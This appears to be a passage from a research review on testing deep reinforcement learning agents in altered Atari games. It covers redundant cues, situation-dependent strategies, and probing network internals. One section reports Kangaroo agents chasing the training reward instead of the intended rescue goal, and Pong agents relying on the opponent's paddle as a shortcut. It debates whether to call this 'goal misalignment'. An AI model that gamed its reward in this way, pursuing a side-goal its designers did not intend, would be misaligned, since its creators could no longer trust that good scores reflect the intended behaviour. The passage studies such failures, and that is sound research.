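The agents and games also differed. In the original game, even the PPO agents scored ten times as much as random play, so scores could fall much further than in Toybox. The shield tests therefore support only the modest conclusions that one Toybox agent's position did not visibly depend on the shields, and that the scores of several DQN-type agents depended heavily on exactly where the shields stood.

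### Two cues that cover for each other

An agent can use a cue and still play normally without it if another cue carries the same information. Suppose an Amidar agent visits the same junction twice, turning left the first time and right the second. Both the displayed score and the pattern of filled segments show which visit it is.

Four rules would produce this behaviour. In the table, "altered" means that the cue looks as it did on the first visit, except in the last column, where it means that the score looks as it would on the second visit.

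| The agent turns right if | 2nd visit, nothing altered | 2nd visit, score altered | 2nd visit, segments altered | 2nd visit, both altered | 1st visit, score altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either cue indicates the second visit | right | right | right | left | right |
| both cues indicate the second visit | right | left | left | left | left |
| the score indicates the second visit | right | left | right | left | right |
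| the segments indicate the second visit | right | right | left | left | left |

All four agents make the same moves in ordinary games, so watching those games would not tell them apart. Altering one cue at a time on the second visit can mislead. The agent that accepts either cue passes both tests, so a researcher might conclude that it uses neither. The agent that requires both cues fails both tests, and a researcher who tested only the score might conclude that it navigates by the score.

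For the agent that accepts either cue, neither cue is necessary and each is sufficient to make it turn right. For the agent that requires both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Changing both cues together, as well as separately, reveals the difference. Let y₁₁ be the share of second visits on which the agent turns right with both cues intact, y₁₀ the share with only the score intact, y₀₁ the share with only the segments intact, and y₀₀ the share with neither. The interaction between the cues is

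I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the agent that accepts either cue, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the agent that requires both, and I = 0 for an agent that uses only one of them. A clearly negative value means that either cue can substitute for the other.

Real agents will rarely give results this clear. The number of conditions also doubles with each added cue, so testing every combination of five cues takes 2⁵ = 32 conditions. Pictures with several altered cues differ more from normal game frames than pictures with one, so the condition with both cues altered needs a sham perturbation of the same total size.

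### Strategies that change with the situation

An agent may use a cue in some situations and ignore it in others, and an average over whole games can hide this. Suppose an Amidar agent responds to enemies only when one is within a few tiles, which happens in 4% of its decisions. If hiding the enemies changes its move in three quarters of those cases, only 3% of all its moves change, but those may be the moves that keep the agent alive.

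The opposite mistake is to generalise from a test of one situation. The Amidar agent escaped an ambush by jumping, but that result did not extend to games without jumps.

The remedy is to divide the test by situation before looking at the results, for example by the direction of the ball or the distance to the nearest enemy. The conclusion should then name the situation, as in "this agent needs to see an enemy when one is within three tiles" rather than "this agent uses enemies".

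### From one agent to an algorithm

According to Tosch and colleagues, testing a single agent is useful for checking that agent before deployment and for proving that a certain behaviour is possible. If one Breakout agent plays well but does not aim for nearly finished tunnels, this proves that its algorithm can produce such agents and refutes the claim that every good Breakout agent aims for tunnels. It does not show that most agents trained the same way ignore them.

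Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and write that their emphasis is on methods of explanation, "not the explanations themselves". Anyone who cites their Amidar experiment as a finding about A2C in general therefore claims more than they do.

Testing more agents supports a claim about an algorithm, but the agents also differ in network design and length of training. In the shield test, PPO and IMPALA coped better than the three DQN-type algorithms, but the reason could be the style of convolutional layers those two apparently share, rather than the algorithms themselves.

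Blüml and colleagues write that deep agents rely on shortcuts "regardless of the algorithm", but IMPALA lost little performance against the frozen Pong opponent, which looks like an exception.

### Sensitivity, reliance, shortcuts and understanding

Papers on altered games often move between four claims as if they were the same.

An agent is **sensitive** to a feature if changing the feature changes the agent's output or behaviour. This is a weak claim, because a network that receives every pixel is probably slightly sensitive to most of what is on the screen.

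An agent **relies** on a feature if the agent's success depends on that feature. In the earlier Pong example, an agent that gave the opponent's paddle a weight of 0.1 would move its own paddle slightly when the opponent's moved, but would still hit the ball. This agent would be sensitive to the opponent's paddle but would not rely on it.

An agent uses a **shortcut** when it relies on something that correlates with success in training but that the task does not require. Researchers must therefore understand the task as well as the agent to identify a shortcut. In Pong, agents that never received the opponent's position won just as easily, so the task does not require that information. In Freeway, a player needs to take account of moving cars. An agent that fails when the cars stop relies on their movement, but the failure alone does not show that this reliance is a shortcut.

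The claim that an agent does not understand its game is much broader, and it is hard to say what would disprove it. Atrey and colleagues object to a claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver on the grounds that they cannot see how anyone could falsify it, and the same objection applies here.

Blüml and colleagues partly avoid the problem with a footnote to their title, which restricts "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to structural simplifications of this kind of task. If "understanding" has an equally narrow meaning, low scores in simplified games are direct evidence that an agent lacks it. But their conclusion that reward alone is not enough to build agents that "truly understand" suggests a broader meaning, and a set of scores can't support that broader claim.

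Agents and people should be judged by the same standard. People's scores also fell in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, and nobody concluded from this that they didn't understand the game.

### Is "misalignment" the right word?

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong agents' dependence on the opponent a case of goal misalignment, meaning that an agent optimises a side-goal that agrees with the intended goal during training but not at test time. Blüml and colleagues use "misaligned" more broadly, to describe a policy that relies on shortcuts.

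The word is defensible because the designers wanted one kind of behaviour and got another, and high training scores hid the difference. Blüml and colleagues argue that checking for this could stop people from deploying agents that might unexpectedly behave differently from how their creators intended. The word is useful because it draws attention to this risk, even if the example is only a game of Pong.

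Kangaroo is the clearest example of agents learning to pursue something other than the intended goal. Ordinary agents collect points by fighting and neglect the joey they are meant to rescue. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with guidance from a person, who can remove unneeded inputs or add rewards. They report a level completion score of 100% for the guided agents in Kangaroo, so the intended goal was achievable.

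The case against saying the agent learned the wrong goal is stronger for Pong. An agent that watches the opponent's paddle may have the intended goal of winning points but a poor way of working out where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues' main repair was to remove the opponent's position from the input, which suggests the problem was the information the agent relied on rather than its goal.

"Misalignment" also suggests that an agent is competently doing something other than what its designers wanted. Many agents in altered games don't seem to do anything competently. A Frostbite agent that scores zero when the ice floes stand still might have a different goal, but it might just have stopped functioning because the scene is unfamiliar.

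The word also covers two problems with different remedies. The Kangaroo agents did what the training reward encouraged, but the designers wanted something else, so the obvious remedy is a better reward. In Pong, the reward was fine, but the training games gave agents little reason to rely on the ball rather than the opponent. The obvious remedy there is to vary the opponent, although Blüml and colleagues cite evidence that training on many generated levels does not by itself prevent misalignment.

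Recordings of games against the frozen opponent would help settle the Pong case. If the agent keeps its paddle level with the frozen one, it is competently pursuing a side-goal, and Delfosse and colleagues' definition fits. If its paddle wanders, the agent is no longer acting competently. Until someone reports such recordings, "shortcut" is the safer word for Pong because it doesn't imply anything about the agent's goal.

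### Evidence from inside the network

Examining the network's internals can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In the shield test, a researcher could train a probe to predict the number of shields on the screen from the last hidden layer. If several kinds of probe failed, the network would probably have discarded the information by that layer, which would support the explanation that the agent ignores the shields. If a probe succeeded, the information would be available to the agent but might not affect its actions.

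To test whether the agent uses information found in its internal activity, the researcher would have to change that activity. The researcher can record the activity for two pictures that differ only in a shield, copy part of it from one case to the other, and see whether the chosen action changes. The picture and the game stay normal, so a strange image or a harder game can't explain the result. The altered activity may still be unlike anything that occurs in ordinary play, so this experiment also needs a sham change as a control.

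The 2025 study of a box-pushing agent also changed the agent's internal activity to redirect its route. The 2025 work on attention trajectories in Atari agents traces an output back through the layers, but tracing alone does not show how play depends on a cue.

Evidence from inside the network would be especially useful when cues are redundant. In the Amidar example, a researcher might find that separate signals for the score and the filled segments both feed into the choice to turn right. Altering one cue at a time would miss this. But a network can also hold the same information in several places, so blocking one signal, like hiding one redundant cue, may not change the agent's behavior.

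Another option is to build agents that people can read, as Delfosse and colleagues did with decision trees. They train a tree to imitate a neural network, and justify this by citing a proof that networks with a common type of unit are equivalent to decision trees. But a tree trained by imitation can reach the same decisions as the network through different computations. Reading the tree therefore shows how an agent that plays with it decides, but gives only indirect evidence about the original network.
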